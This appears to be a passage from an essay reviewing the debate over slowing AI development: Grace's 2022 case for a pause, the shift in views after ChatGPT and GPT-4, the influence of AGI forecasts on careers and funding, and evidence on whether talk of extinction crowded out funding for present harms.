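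She disputes the objection that nobody would be persuaded. The median machine learning researcher in surveys gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity, and the strangers she talked to, many of them Uber drivers, often shared the worry. Chats with drivers are a poor sample, but later polls in which Americans preferred safety rules to speed suggest she was right about the public. Officials were harder to persuade. One critic of the essay recalled that President Obama's scientific advisers had considered Bostrom's book and set it aside because the threat wasn't immediate.

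Grace responds to the objections that any delay would be short and that regulators would be clumsy. She argues that even one extra year gives eight billion people another year each, in which alignment research, politics and public opinion can all change. She also argues that regulators who don't understand a technology often slow it down, usually by accident. This is true, but they can also slow down the wrong part of it.

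The objections to a pause that have lasted best hold that speed now may be safer, a point on which Grace says only that the arguments could go either way. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah argued that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, so AI would make a larger jump once it ended. He also thought restrictions would mostly bind the companies that already took safety seriously. Others pointed out that alignment researchers had achieved little before 2020, when they had no general-purpose systems to study. That is a good argument against having paused in 2015, but a weaker one against pausing now, when researchers have many capable models to examine.

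Grace thanks Leopold Aschenbrenner, among others, for discussion or encouragement, and cites an earlier piece in which he advised scepticism about "radical inside-view schemes" for steering the long-run future. He published *Situational Awareness* eighteen months after Grace's essay, so knowing the case for slowing down evidently wasn't enough to persuade him.

### The change after 2022

Grace's essay came out on 22 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and eight days later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful systems. A week after that, Yudkowsky argued in *Time* for shutting down development altogether. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement on the risk of extinction that contained no remedy. In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*,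 Grace (2023) put her case to general readers and argued that the winner of an AI race might be the AI itself.

Later proposals were more detailed. In 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposed an international halt, and in 2026, *AI 2040* described a negotiated slowdown.

Yudkowsky's writing shows that a remedy can change while the scenario stays much the same. In 2022, in a passage Grace quotes, he wrote that people could not just decide not to build AGI. His reason was that if the leading laboratories held back, weaker ones would build it later without a complete worldwide halt to hardware and software progress. Three years later he and Soares proposed almost exactly that halt, which he now counted among the available options.

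Grace's essay is a better candidate than *Situational Awareness* or *AI 2027*, which appeared in 2024 and 2025, too late to have started this change. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong later guessed that the essay had been very influential, and recalled that slowing AI down became a much more common goal among the people around them at about that time. But Grace wrote that other people had "lately" come to the same view. The essay also appeared just as millions of people were seeing from ChatGPT what AI could do, and the pause letter followed GPT-4 too closely to be a coincidence.

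AI progress probably caused most of the change, by making the danger easier to believe in and the public easier to reach. The essay may have mattered more to people who were already worried and needed answers to the objections they kept hearing. In January 2026, however, Amodei still held that nobody could stop AI or slow it much, which is close to what Altman had written to Musk in 2015.

### Careers and grants

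There is little evidence that forecasts of early AGI influenced careers and funding. GiveWell's 2015 review suggests that at least one funder didn't need such forecasts. GiveWell cited surveys in which many researchers gave a substantial chance of human-level AI within 10 to 40 years, but it considered the timing highly uncertain and still favoured preparing because the stakes were so large.

By 2025, forecasts of when AGI would arrive played a bigger part in the field's choices than they had ten years earlier. That year the careers charity 80,000 Hours said it would concentrate on AGI, partly because AGI might arrive by 2030. It made that decision shortly before *AI 2027* came out, so the scenario wasn't the cause.

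Beliefs about what is possible also seem to affect what people work on. When one technical safety researcher listed the considerations that would decide their next job, the first was that AI progress wouldn't stop. People who take the danger seriously but think someone can slow AI down may decide differently. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* argues that safety researchers were increasingly refusing to work on AI capabilities, or anything that might speed them up, and that this did more harm than good. A survey asking people why they had changed jobs would be more useful than these anecdotes, though respondents might credit a famous document for a decision they had already made.

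### Did extinction crowd out present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts individual readers from present harms. Many critics claimed in 2023 that it also drew institutions away from those harms. Testing that claim requires different evidence, such as grants, laws and media attention.

*Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports interviews with 25 scholars in the summer of 2020. The scholars thought that the dominant stories about AI swung between threats and miracle cures, and that stories about everyday uses were missing. Some felt that superintelligence and existential risk, while important, might distract people from what AI could already do. They were just as critical of technology companies' optimism. Chubb and colleagues say they studied what experts believed about these stories, so the interviews show that the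 worry about distraction predates ChatGPT, but not whether it was justified.

Someone who works in AI governance, and who is closer to the people worried about extinction, collected data on the question in late 2023. The grants included these, to three organisations that focus on present harms:

| Funder and recipient | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ford Foundation to the Algorithmic Justice League | $114,000 | $443,000 |
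| Ford Foundation to the Distributed AI Research Institute | $333,000 | $550,000 |
| MacArthur Foundation to AI for the People | $100,000 | $175,000 |

In November 2023, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. However, the data include no 2023 grant from MacArthur to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which MacArthur had given $1 million in 2021.

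The same person modelled Google searches. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, interest in copyright fell by about 0.3 and interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose by about 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The modeller assumed that nothing except general interest in AI drove both kinds of search, but admitted this was unlikely.

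Governments varied in how much they focused on catastrophic risks. Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with these risks, but also with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. At the British government's AI summit a few days later, three of the four discussions about risks concerned subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to dealing with the other harms.

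These figures make a sudden collapse in support for work on present harms very unlikely. They are weaker evidence against a gradual loss, because they cover only a few months and foundations plan grants well ahead. They also compare 2023 with earlier years, but the relevant comparison is with a 2023 in which nobody had talked about extinction. Interest in all AI topics was growing, so an organisation could have received more money than before but less than it would have without that talk.

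Newer evidence on institutions is mostly testimony. In 2025 Narayanan, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology" and had once made the distraction argument, said publicly that he had been wrong about it. He thought the fear about policy had not come true either, because the two camps had often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, though they were generally unwilling to work together. Some people who worry about extinction now make the opposite complaint, that officials in Washington associate the word "safety" with campaigns against bias and stop listening when they hear it.
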